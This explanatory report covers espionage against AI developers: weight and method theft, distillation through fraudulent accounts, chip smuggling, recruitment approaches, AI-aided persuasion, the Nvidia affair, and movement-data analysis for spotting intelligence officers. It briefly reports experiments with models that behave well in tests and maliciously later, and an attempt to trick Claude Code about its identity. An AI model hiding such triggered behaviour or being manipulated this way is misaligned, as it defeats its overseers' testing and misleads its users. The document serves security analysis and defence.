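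The weights still need the strongest protection, because they contain the results of all those methods at once. A company can keep them on a few machines, limit how much data leaves the building and require two people to approve a copy. These measures can't protect a method that 50 researchers remember and can explain in a sentence. A company can tell fewer people about the method, but researchers who don't know what their colleagues have found will waste time rediscovering it. Someone who learns the methods can improve every model they train from then on, while the weights would give them only one model.

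### Other routes to the same advantage

A foreign developer that wants to catch up can often break into a rival's network more quickly than it can recruit an insider, although a break-in yields only what somebody has written down. An intruder can take thousands of documents in a night, and AI has made it easier to work out which ones matter. In 2025, for example, Anthropic caught a Chinese group that had used Claude to sort a technology company's stolen data by intelligence value.

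Hiring people away is usually legal, and it brings know-how that no document contains. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are very hard to build even with stolen blueprints and which take teams of engineers with decades of experience to keep running. China has attracted researchers with generous offers, through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and has also used coercion. But a hired researcher's knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave, and the old employer knows exactly who has left. Lohn expects intruders to be able to steal more of this know-how as companies write it down for AI agents to use.

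Feith estimates that America's leading AI chips are about five times as powerful as China's best, and lists the ways around US export controls: buying chips, renting them in a data centre abroad, smuggling them, stealing the technology or building equivalents. Smugglers rely on distributors, shell companies and freight firms, often in Southeast Asia, and Lohn estimates that the trade is worth billions of dollars. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese developers have also carried their training data to data centres abroad and used the chips there. Washington relaxed its rules on some Nvidia and AMD chips in January, but the US commerce secretary told senators in April that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

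Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without copying the weights. Toner stresses that it cannot reproduce a whole model and only speeds up or replaces some stages of building one.

Human sources can do things that none of these routes can. They can answer follow-up questions, such as why a company dropped a promising method or which of two conflicting documents is right. They hear about plans before anybody writes them down and, unlike a hired researcher, stay at the company as the plans change. They can also tell a foreign service whether material it got by other means is genuine, or give intruders a password. Some sources could also do damage. The Cipher Brief describes experiments in which researchers trained models that behaved well in tests and maliciously later, and warns that China could try something similar with American systems.

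Recruiting a source, however, can take months or years, the source may have access to only one part of the company, and an arrest can cause a diplomatic crisis. A service that only needs a better programming model has easier and less risky options, which helps explain why most of the public argument has been about distillation.

### The dispute over distillation

To distil a model, a developer uses an ordinary account to send a strong model many questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model on them. It can also have the strong model grade the attempts of the model being trained, which is how DeepSeek used Claude. The technique is common and often legitimate. Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner writes that people in the field largely accept such research unless the researchers are building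 a competing product. American companies object when a competitor distils their models through false accounts and against their terms of service.

The accusations began after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. OpenAI and Microsoft soon alleged that DeepSeek had copied from ChatGPT. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI repeated the charge and accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood, who testified to the House committee on China in April. Google described similar attempts to copy from Gemini.

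Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax, which was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning. Resellers ran the accounts, and one network controlled more than 20,000 at a time, mixing distillation with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

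These figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a simple limit on volume would also catch paying customers. Toner makes a similar point about most of the measures that companies might take. As with alerts about employees, catching more of the guilty also means affecting more innocent people.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomes this but predicts that competition law will hinder it. US regulators advised in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, except for anything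 that might reveal business details or affect prices, which data about a rival's customers could easily do.

According to Feith, the White House made the same accusation that month, saying that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on a huge scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave a more detailed warning. The three agencies, responsible for signals intelligence, civilian cyber defence and domestic counterintelligence, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude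 Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but their grounds for this are weaker. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which strongly suggest that the companies wanted the answers but are poor evidence of how much the answers helped. Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, although a small set of good worked answers can make a big difference late in training. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese developers keep up. Just Security favours sanctions on the companies but concedes that outsiders can hardly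 measure how much they gain from distillation.

Some details are puzzling too. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet both came out months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

Distilling a competitor's model may not be a crime. Lohn is unsure whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover it, and a Senate bill introduced in April aimed to settle part of the question. For now, the strongest complaint is breach of contract. The American companies are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on data from across the internet, sometimes in ways that may have broken other people's rules.

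### More targets and more collectors

An AI developer depends on many other companies, and a spy who can't get into the developer can try them instead. Feith counts TSMC, American chip companies and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, as counterintelligence targets.

Data-centre firms hold copies of the weights and also control a great deal of electricity. In July 2026 a routine fault in Virginia caused data centres to switch about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid to backup generators, which disturbed voltage as far away as Chicago. Feith worries that somebody with hidden access to the centres' power equipment, much of which has Chinese parts, could cause the same thing on purpose. A foreign service might therefore want access to a data centre even if it had no interest in AI.

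Start-ups are the hardest to protect in time. Feith describes a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a small company's technology becomes worth a foreign service's attention. A firm that no security official had heard of six months earlier can cross it when a prototype suddenly works or the armed forces come to rely on a new material. The US government has no systematic way of noticing this and often finds out when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

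China appears most often in public accounts of who is spying on AI developers, partly because American agencies and companies look hardest for Chinese spying. The New York Times investigation that IANS summarises also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Not every suspicious case involves a state. A former OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. He denies it, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government.

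The United States also gathers intelligence on foreign technology. Baker wrote in 2018 that nations will try to steal each other's AI, and he made no exception for his own. The US government has long considered it legitimate to spy on foreign technology for national security, but not to steal trade secrets to help its own companies. Lohn recalls hopes that China might accept this distinction after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2015, but sees little sign of restraint now. The distinction is hard to apply to AI, because the same model can write advertising copy and find flaws in a foreign army's software. To assess China's military AI, an American agency would have to study commercial developers such as DeepSeek, whose models the Chinese armed forces have bought.

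### How much espionage matters

Sceptics can explain much of China's progress without any spying. Chinese developers read the same published research as everyone else and do good research of their own, and Toner warns against making policy as if their advances rested solely on theft. Chinese companies also lead in open models, which anyone can download, and the American companies they overtook had no open models worth stealing. In a November 2026 joint report with another committee, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) put more weight on copying. Its chairman and his colleague concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This claim is mainly about distillation, and even if it is true, it is very little evidence of what human sources have contributed.

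Estimates of the espionage tend to be confident and hard to check. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a private firm that has worked with the US government, concluded that China's Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer (The Washington Times, 2025). It based this on interviews with researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers. People like these can establish that a company's security is poor, but it takes other evidence to show that a spy got in, let alone what the spy took and whether it was useful.

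Official counts have a different weakness. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from cleared contractors and universities in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, the number of suspicious contacts that those organisations reported fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. Spies may have become more active, or the agency may have become better at identifying them. The figures also don't separate AI companies from other organisations.

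Many of the people who describe the threat also gain from it. American developers compete with cheap Chinese models and would benefit from restrictions on them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Fear of spies can also be an excuse for secrecy. Toner argues that companies should disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train their models to pursue and their reasons for thinking a model is safe. Hardly any of this is among the secrets a rival would want.

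None of this shows that espionage is rare or harmless. Frontier AI developers have been obvious targets for only a few years, and about half of the American spies in Herbig's data who began after 1990 spied for at least a year, so a source recruited in 2025 could easily still be at work. A single theft could also have a larger effect than spying does on average. A state that would catch up in seven months anyway might still pay a great deal for an unreleased hacking model during a crisis.

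The uncertainty is a reason to concentrate protection on the few secrets whose theft would do the most damage, and to be careful about measures that affect whole groups of people. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that some witnesses at a House hearing in June cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Lohn adds that the United States has long attracted and kept talented foreigners, and that American policies that repelled them have helped China's recruitment drive. A company that treats its Chinese-born researchers as suspects may lose some of them to a competitor in Beijing, which would then get their knowledge legally.

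## Recognising an approach to an employee

An intelligence officer's first contact with a company's employee usually looks like something the employee would welcome. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, explains in Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that an approach may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. AI has made these early steps much easier, because it can find suitable people, write to them and invent somebody for them to talk to. It is less helpful for getting a frightened person to hand over a file.

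### A message from a recruiter

One of the best-documented cases predates today's AI. In 2018 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean student who worked for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consultancy and advertised jobs. According to the US Justice Department's 2020 account of his guilty plea, he received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to his handlers and paid some people to write reports. The networking site he used constantly suggested new people to contact, so he didn't have to find them all himself.

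People in Yeo's position look for employees who are short of money or unhappy at work. Their targets receive flattering messages and an offer of well-paid evening work writing reports. The first report might need only public information, but later ones need an insider's view. By then the target has taken money and may be embarrassed to ask who the client is.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center told current and former officials to watch for Chinese intelligence officers posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks. MI5 sent members of Parliament a similar warning that November about two LinkedIn profiles of supposed recruiters.

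AI reduces the work of choosing targets and writing to them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested software that searched the web for information about 101 volunteers and wrote each one a personal email containing a link. The software's profiles of the volunteers were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. About 54% of the people who got an AI-written email clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in ordinary junk email. When a person corrected the AI's work, the share rose only from 54% to 56%.

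AI researchers are especially easy to profile, because they put their names on papers, give public talks and list their employers online. It would be surprising if a large intelligence service didn't use AI for this, but there is less evidence about which services do. *Woman Who Targeted Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Recruited* (2026), a short unsigned article on ChinaTechNews, reports that China's Ministry of State Security uses AI to pick and profile targets, but gives no details.

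Someone who clicks on a message is still far from agreeing to spy. Somebody has to judge whether a person who replies is tempted, curious or already talking to the FBI, and mistakes have serious consequences for the intelligence officer.

### Paid advice and invitations to speak

Experts often get legitimate requests to share their knowledge. Investors pay them for an hour on the phone, and universities cover their travel for a lecture. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. His hosts paid his expenses and a fee of $3,500. One of them, Xu Yanjun, introduced himself as an official of a science association but was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security.

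AI could help with the correspondence for such a visit, and help an officer who knows little about engines understand an answer and ask a sensible follow-up question. A stranger who seems to know the field should therefore reassure an employee less than before. People still have to host the lecture, pay the fee and have dinner with the employee, who then has names, places and dates to report.

### How persuasive AI is

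Several experiments have compared how persuasive AI and people are. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated social and political questions online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without them, it was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

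*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people offered a bonus for success could steer others towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz. Quiz-takers followed Claude's advice about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders', and Claude had the advantage even when arguing for a wrong answer.

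Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts both helped far more, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims. If the finding on tailoring carries over to spying, a detailed profile is more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to tell them.

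These results may not carry over to recruiting a human source. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a tax or a quiz answer, whereas a source risks prison. The experiments also lasted only minutes, while an intelligence officer may spend months building a friendship. But all of the experiments used models that are now well out of date, so the results probably understate what AI can do.

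*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025), the closest experiment to a real approach, studied romance scams, in which criminals build an intimate relationship by text before asking for money. A small group of volunteers exchanged messages for a week with an AI and with human operators, without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over.

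Development, the slow stage of building a friendship, has always limited how many people one officer can pursue. Software could keep up friendly conversations with hundreds of employees and alert the officer when one of them complained about a manager or mentioned a debt. However, nobody asked the volunteers in the study to betray an employer. A relationship that exists only in text also becomes suspicious when one side keeps finding reasons not to meet.

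A video call is no longer enough to confirm who someone is. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suspected that an email from the chief financial officer was a fraud. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes, and transferred about $25 million. Staff can't be expected to spot fakes this good by eye, but they can end the call and ring the person back on a number from the company directory, which works however realistic the fake is.

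### Applicants with false identities

Some spies and fraudsters apply for a job at a company instead of recruiting someone who already works there. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American firm that trains other companies' staff in security, unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant had used a real American's identity, so the check found nothing wrong. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. When the new employee's computer arrived, it began loading malicious software, and KnowBe4's security team cut it off the same evening.

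North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state, though an engineer's access is just as useful for stealing secrets. These workers used to need good English and real technical skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes North Korean workers who used Claude to invent work histories, pass coding tests and then do the job. Some seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without it. AI has therefore enlarged the pool of people North Korea can send.

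These schemes still need accomplices in the target country to receive the company's laptop, keep it switched on at a local address and sometimes lend a bank account. The first day of work is therefore a good time to check identity, by having new employees collect their laptops in person and show a passport. This would be a serious problem for someone in another country but only a minor inconvenience for a real employee.

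### What the official figures count

The best regular figures on approaches come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which collects reports from companies that hold US government secrets. DCSA (2026) found that submitting a résumé was the most common method, at 28% of reported attempts. Exploiting experts, for instance by paying for a consultation, accounted for 21%, and exploiting business dealings such as partnerships for 16%. Email was the most common channel, at 32%, which overlaps with the résumé figure because résumés can arrive by email. People or organisations in East Asia and the Pacific were behind 43% of the incidents.

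The agency's totals work out at about one incident for every 12 reports in the 2024 fiscal year (2,700 from 32,000) and one for every eight in 2025 (2,900 from 22,000).

These ratios, 8% in one year and 13% in the next, only roughly measure how often employees' suspicions were correct. Several reports may concern the same incident. The agency may have set aside a report that was correct but too thin to act on, and each incident it counted reflects an analyst's judgement, not a conviction. The ratio may have risen because employees became better at recognising approaches, because companies stopped forwarding junk, or because analysts lowered their standards.

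The ratios also leave out approaches that nobody reported, which probably distorts the ranking of methods. Résumés may appear to be the most common method only because they arrive in writing at a department that keeps records, while someone who befriends an employee at a conference leaves no paperwork and may never seem suspicious.

The figures may not apply directly to AI companies. Defence contractors with clearances have to report suspicious contacts, but a start-up with no government work does not. The agency also lists aeronautic systems and software among the most sought-after technologies. The figures are still good evidence that spies use ordinary business channels, and that recruiters and human resources staff need briefing as much as engineers do.

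### The Nvidia affair

Romance is at the centre of the best-known case of 2026, though it isn't among the leading methods in the agency's list. Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Alice Huang, no relation, is a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Some of the chips went to data centres in South-east Asia that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba. US officials suspect that others reached China illegally.

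Most of what is known about the intelligence comes from anonymous sources. In October the New York Times reported that the US government had identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, a loose term for someone who helps a service, and that surveillance aimed at her had picked up Jensen Huang. A later Times article, carried by The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), added that she was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. This overlapped with at least part of the affair. According to the same sources, American agencies also have evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry.

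Even if all of this is right, the kind of approach remains unclear. The ministry may have sent her to start a relationship with him, or it may have discovered an existing relationship and asked her about it. She may also have tried to please an officer for the sake of her business. Nvidia could have lost secrets in any of these ways, but only a plan to seduce him would be the "honey trap" of spy fiction.

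On 5 December the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a Times report quoted in *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (Political Wire, 2026). His confirmation carries some weight because he can see the underlying intelligence, but he did not publish that intelligence. Ratcliffe also emphasised that all Chinese nationals have to share information with Chinese intelligence, a point that Geraghty (2026) takes up in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*. This is a poor argument that any individual is a spy, because the duty applies to more than a billion people.

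Others have been more doubtful. President Trump told reporters in November that nobody had determined whether Alice Huang was a spy, as Hindustan Times reported in *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) points out that public records don't establish that she was an intelligence asset or that anyone illegally diverted chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegation "nothing but smears against China", according to AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Alice Huang did not respond to the Times, and Tatlow (2026) could not reach her for *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*.

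[Executive] first described their relationship as normal dealings with a customer. In early November he acknowledged an affair, without naming the woman, and [company]'s board opened an investigation. He resigned on 12 November after [newspaper] reported another affair, with a subordinate at [company]. [Politician] publicly urged the company to take him back, and on 23 November it announced that the board had unanimously reinstated him. Articles from mid-November that describe him as the former chief executive are therefore out of date.

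The board said it was confident that his return posed no risk to national security, citing advice from senior government officials. It reached this view before its own investigation had finished, and just after the president of the same government had asked for his return. A committee of independent directors is continuing the investigation with outside lawyers. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

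Congress questioned him twice in December. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports that on 1 December, in an interview with House members that lasted more than 11 hours, he denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the committee's Republican majority, reports that at least once, in China, she had unmonitored access to a phone and a computer that held sensitive Nvidia information. He also testified that he had not known that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology, or that the FBI had publicly warned about Chinese spying. The committee's account is a list of points against him, not a transcript. Even so, it doesn't contradict his denial, because someone can copy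 information from an unattended phone without the owner handing it over.

Two days later he admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not volunteer my affairs" to the board, and said that the directors had not asked until recently (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. He also testified that Alice Huang had requested a meeting with Nvidia to discuss "things she's interested in" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang testimony live updates*, 2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. This doesn't settle whether Chinese intelligence targeted him, because someone can be targeted without breaking any law.

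The government seems to have missed an obvious chance to limit the damage. According to the Times, officials never gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, which is a private warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone. Yet advisers told Trump about Alice Huang's links at least twice before the story broke, and both times he played down their concerns and made clear that he didn't want to intervene. There can be good reasons to delay a warning, since the target may repeat it to the suspect and reveal the surveillance. But the risk of staying silent grows with the target's access, and Jensen Huang, as chief executive, has more access to Nvidia's secrets than almost anyone.

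None of these accounts describes AI playing a part in the approach. The two met in person, and a video from May 2025 shows them talking in a Taipei restaurant. Training staff only to spot fake profiles would not have prepared them for an approach made in person.

### Noticing, recording and reporting

Employees need to notice a pattern and tell somebody who can check it. They can't prove that a new acquaintance is an intelligence officer, and they don't need to. The first four signs in this table come from O'Neill, and the last comes from the Yeo case. The table also lists innocent reasons because most people who show any one of these signs are not spies.

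| Sign | Common innocent reason | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship moves unusually quickly | Two people like each other | Who made the first contact, when and how |
| The person keeps asking about sensitive business matters | Curiosity, or a sales pitch | The questions, as exactly as possible |
| The person wants to meet influential colleagues | Ordinary networking | Which colleagues, and the reason given |
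| The person encourages secrecy | An affair, or a confidential job offer | What to keep secret, and from whom |
| The pay is far too high for the work | A rich client in a hurry | The amount, and who really paid it |

A fake account can disappear overnight, so the employee should first save the messages and the profile, then report the contact before replying again. Confronting the person or setting a trap is a bad idea because it will hurt an innocent acquaintance or show a real intelligence officer what gave the approach away.

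The security team can usually start with quick checks, such as ringing the supposed employer, finding out whether the consultancy exists, and asking whether other staff have heard from the same account. A message to one engineer may be an ordinary job offer, but it is much more worrying if nine people who all work on one unreleased model received it, a pattern no single recipient could have seen. The team also needs to know what the employee has already shared, so that it can protect those files or projects. If the team is still suspicious after these checks, a company in the United States would normally call the FBI.

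In the GE case, the FBI contacted the company, and the engineer agreed to cooperate and stay in touch with Xu. When Xu asked for technical information, the engineer sent a document that the company had approved. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, and they arranged to meet in Belgium. Belgian police arrested Xu there in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An employee should continue a contact like this only under the authorities' direction.

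This procedure probably fails most often because people are embarrassed. The person with the most to report may have accepted money, lied to a spouse or boasted about secret work, and every week of delay makes the story harder to tell. A company can help by promising not to punish people for an approach they report early. It can't promise to overlook everything, but it can let staff report the contact first and leave out irrelevant private details.

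Too many reports are a smaller problem than reports about the wrong things. If each of a company's 5,000 employees reported one harmless contact a year, the security team would receive about 20 reports every working day, enough to occupy one analyst at 20 minutes each. Reports should describe what somebody did, because if employees start reporting colleagues for having Chinese relatives or a foreign accent, the team will waste its time and innocent people will stop trusting it.

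Senior executives are the hardest to help, partly because their jobs require them to meet rich and well-connected strangers. According to Ma, O'Neill warns that by the time security staff raise a concern, an executive may be too attached to the new acquaintance to accept it. O'Neill recommends giving other people a way to intervene when that happens. For a chief executive, those people have to be the board, since everyone else at the company works for the chief executive. Nvidia's directors could not act on a relationship they didn't know about, so somebody below the chief executive must be able to reach them directly.

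It is uncertain whether briefing staff makes much difference. Good trials of counterintelligence briefings are hard to find, because real approaches are rare and a company seldom learns which ones its staff missed. Training against phishing, which uses emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, is much easier to test. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees were only 1.7% less likely to fall for them than untrained ones.

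Encouraging employees to report suspicious approaches looks more promising than training them to spot one. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Training that appeared when someone fell for a fake email did not make people more careful, and may have made them less careful. But employees kept using a button for reporting suspicious emails throughout the study, and enough of them used it for the company to detect new attacks quickly. An approach by a charming stranger is harder to recognise than a bad email, so a briefing may do most good by telling people whom to call and showing them that somebody will answer.

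## Finding intelligence officers and their meetings

An employee can report an intelligence officer only after the officer has approached them. A state security service can start with the officer instead, using camera networks, phone records, border controls and bank data that no private company can demand. Software can search far more of these records than people could read, so watching officers has become much cheaper. The software still works far better on officers the service already suspects than on strangers.

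### From a list of officers to a lead

The service starts by listing known and suspected officers. Some names come from allies, defectors or earlier cases, and others from stolen data. Foreign Policy's December 2020 article *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* describes a Chinese campaign that used such data. With a good list, the service can center its search on a few hundred people instead of a whole country.

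It then gathers records about those people. The *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, sorts such records into five kinds: camera images, signals from phones and other devices, payments, travel, and online activity.

Someone has to match these records to people, because a camera records a face, a phone company records a number, and a bank records an account. Removing names from the records doesn't prevent matching. The inspector general cites MIT research in which four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90% of the time. Mistakes in matching carry through to all later analysis, so if the service links a stranger's phone to an officer, it could spend months studying the stranger's friends.

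Next, software learns each officer's routine. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) adapts a technique for sorting documents by topic. The software divides each day into time slots, labels each slot with an activity such as home or work, and looks for patterns that many people share. In an American travel survey it found six, including a nine-to-five working day, a student's day and a day at home. It describes each person's day as a mixture of these patterns, perhaps 70% working day, 25% leisure and 5% staying at home. It predicts the next day's mixture from the person's history and flags days that differ too much from the prediction, even if the person visited only familiar places.

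Researchers test such software on abnormal visits that they plant themselves. *NUMOSIM* (2024) provides a simulated Los Angeles with a small number of these visits hidden in it. On this data, *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) achieved an average precision of 0.195 for single visits and 0.576 for people, compared with 0.078 and 0.146 for the best of the earlier methods tested. Average precision is the share of flagged items that are truly abnormal, averaged over stricter and looser settings. By this measure, about four in five of the flagged visits were still normal. A real officer trying to look ordinary would probably be harder to spot than a planted visit.

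Azarijoo and colleagues call the whole field "still underexplored", but intelligence agencies are interested in it. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, paid for *BeSTAD* (2025), another method for finding unusual behaviour in movement data.

Once the service has a suspect, it can also search past records. *CIA forced to curb spying in Lebanon* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes the abduction of a Muslim cleric from a Milan street in 2003. Two years later, an Italian prosecutor used old phone records to help identify 26 Americans who he said had taken part. A judge later convicted 23 of them in their absence, including the CIA's former base chief in Milan. Stored records are especially useful against spies because an officer's meeting may look harmless until somebody learns who the officer is.

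The process produces a short list of people and encounters for investigators to check. They may find that a suspicious late-night trip was a hospital visit, or that the stranger an officer meets every Thursday is a tennis coach.

### Why coincidences pile up

The most valuable lead is often someone who repeatedly appears near the officer. Co-location analysis searches movement records for such people. Repeated encounters are more significant when they would rarely happen by chance.

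Suppose a city has 5 million phones, and an officer comes near 1,000 of them each day for 100 days. If people moved at random, any one phone would have a 0.02% chance of being near the officer on a given day. There are 4,950 ways to choose two days out of 100, so the expected number of phones near the officer on two days is:

5,000,000 × 4,950 × 0.0002² = 990

Requiring each phone to be somewhere else on the other 98 days reduces this to about 970. The same calculation gives about six phones for three days and about 0.03 for four days or more. A phone near the officer on four different days would therefore look very suspicious.

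Real people don't move at random, however. They take the same train every morning, buy lunch near the office and live on the same street for years. Suppose that 20,000 people live or work in the officer's part of town, and that each has a 2% chance of being near the officer on any day. They account for 400 of the 1,000 daily encounters, and the other 600 are still random. The officer meets no more people than before, but the results change completely:

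| Days near the officer | Phones, if everyone moves at random | Phones, if 20,000 people share the officer's part of town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98,000 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 970 | 5,800 |
| 3 | 6 | 3,600 |
| 4 or more | 0.03 | 2,800 |

A source who meets the officer once a month would be near the officer on about three of the 100 days, as would 3,600 innocent people. Watching 50 officers would produce more coincidences, although many neighbours would appear on several lists if the officers all worked at one embassy.

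Knowing the officer's routine helps analysts narrow the list. If they ignore encounters near the officer's home and work and on the usual routes between them, perhaps only 50 encounters a day remain. If those were random, only two or three phones would be near the officer on two different days in the whole period, so a second encounter in an unusual place would deserve a closer look. Some innocent people would still appear on the list, because people with similar jobs and tastes go to the same receptions and restaurants.

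NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), a secret paper leaked the following year, describes how the agency dealt with the problem. One program gave a pair of phones one point for being in the same area within an hour of each other, and half a point if the gap was within two hours. Another discarded pairs whose owners could not reasonably have reached a meeting place within ten minutes of each other. The paper separates people who merely travel alike from people with a real connection, but warns analysts not to discard the first group too quickly, because there may be a connection the analysts don't know about.

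One of the tools could return "enormous" lists, so an analyst might look only at the top 10 or 100 candidates. The paper ends by suggesting that an independent organisation test all the tools on data with known answers. This implies that the NSA didn't yet know how the tools compared in accuracy.

Officers can use the same method to protect themselves. *New Documents Show How the NSA Infers Relationships* (Soltani and Gellman, 2013) describes Fast Follower, a program for identifying people who might be following an American officer abroad by finding phones that moved with the officer. The article describes the program as though it worked, but the only tests recorded in the NSA's own paper used made-up data.

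Co-location data can also reveal real friendships. Hsu and colleagues used visits that people in Tokyo had logged on Foursquare to guess which of them were connected on the app. Their software's top ten guesses included a real connection 78% of the time. Unlike these people, an officer and a source try to avoid meeting openly or often.

### Lebanon in 2011

The best-known case of phone records exposing spies predates today's AI. In 2011 the CIA suspended some operations in Beirut after Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militant group, and the Lebanese authorities caught several of its informants. An anonymous source told the Los Angeles Times that up to a dozen informants had been compromised, but US officials disputed that figure.

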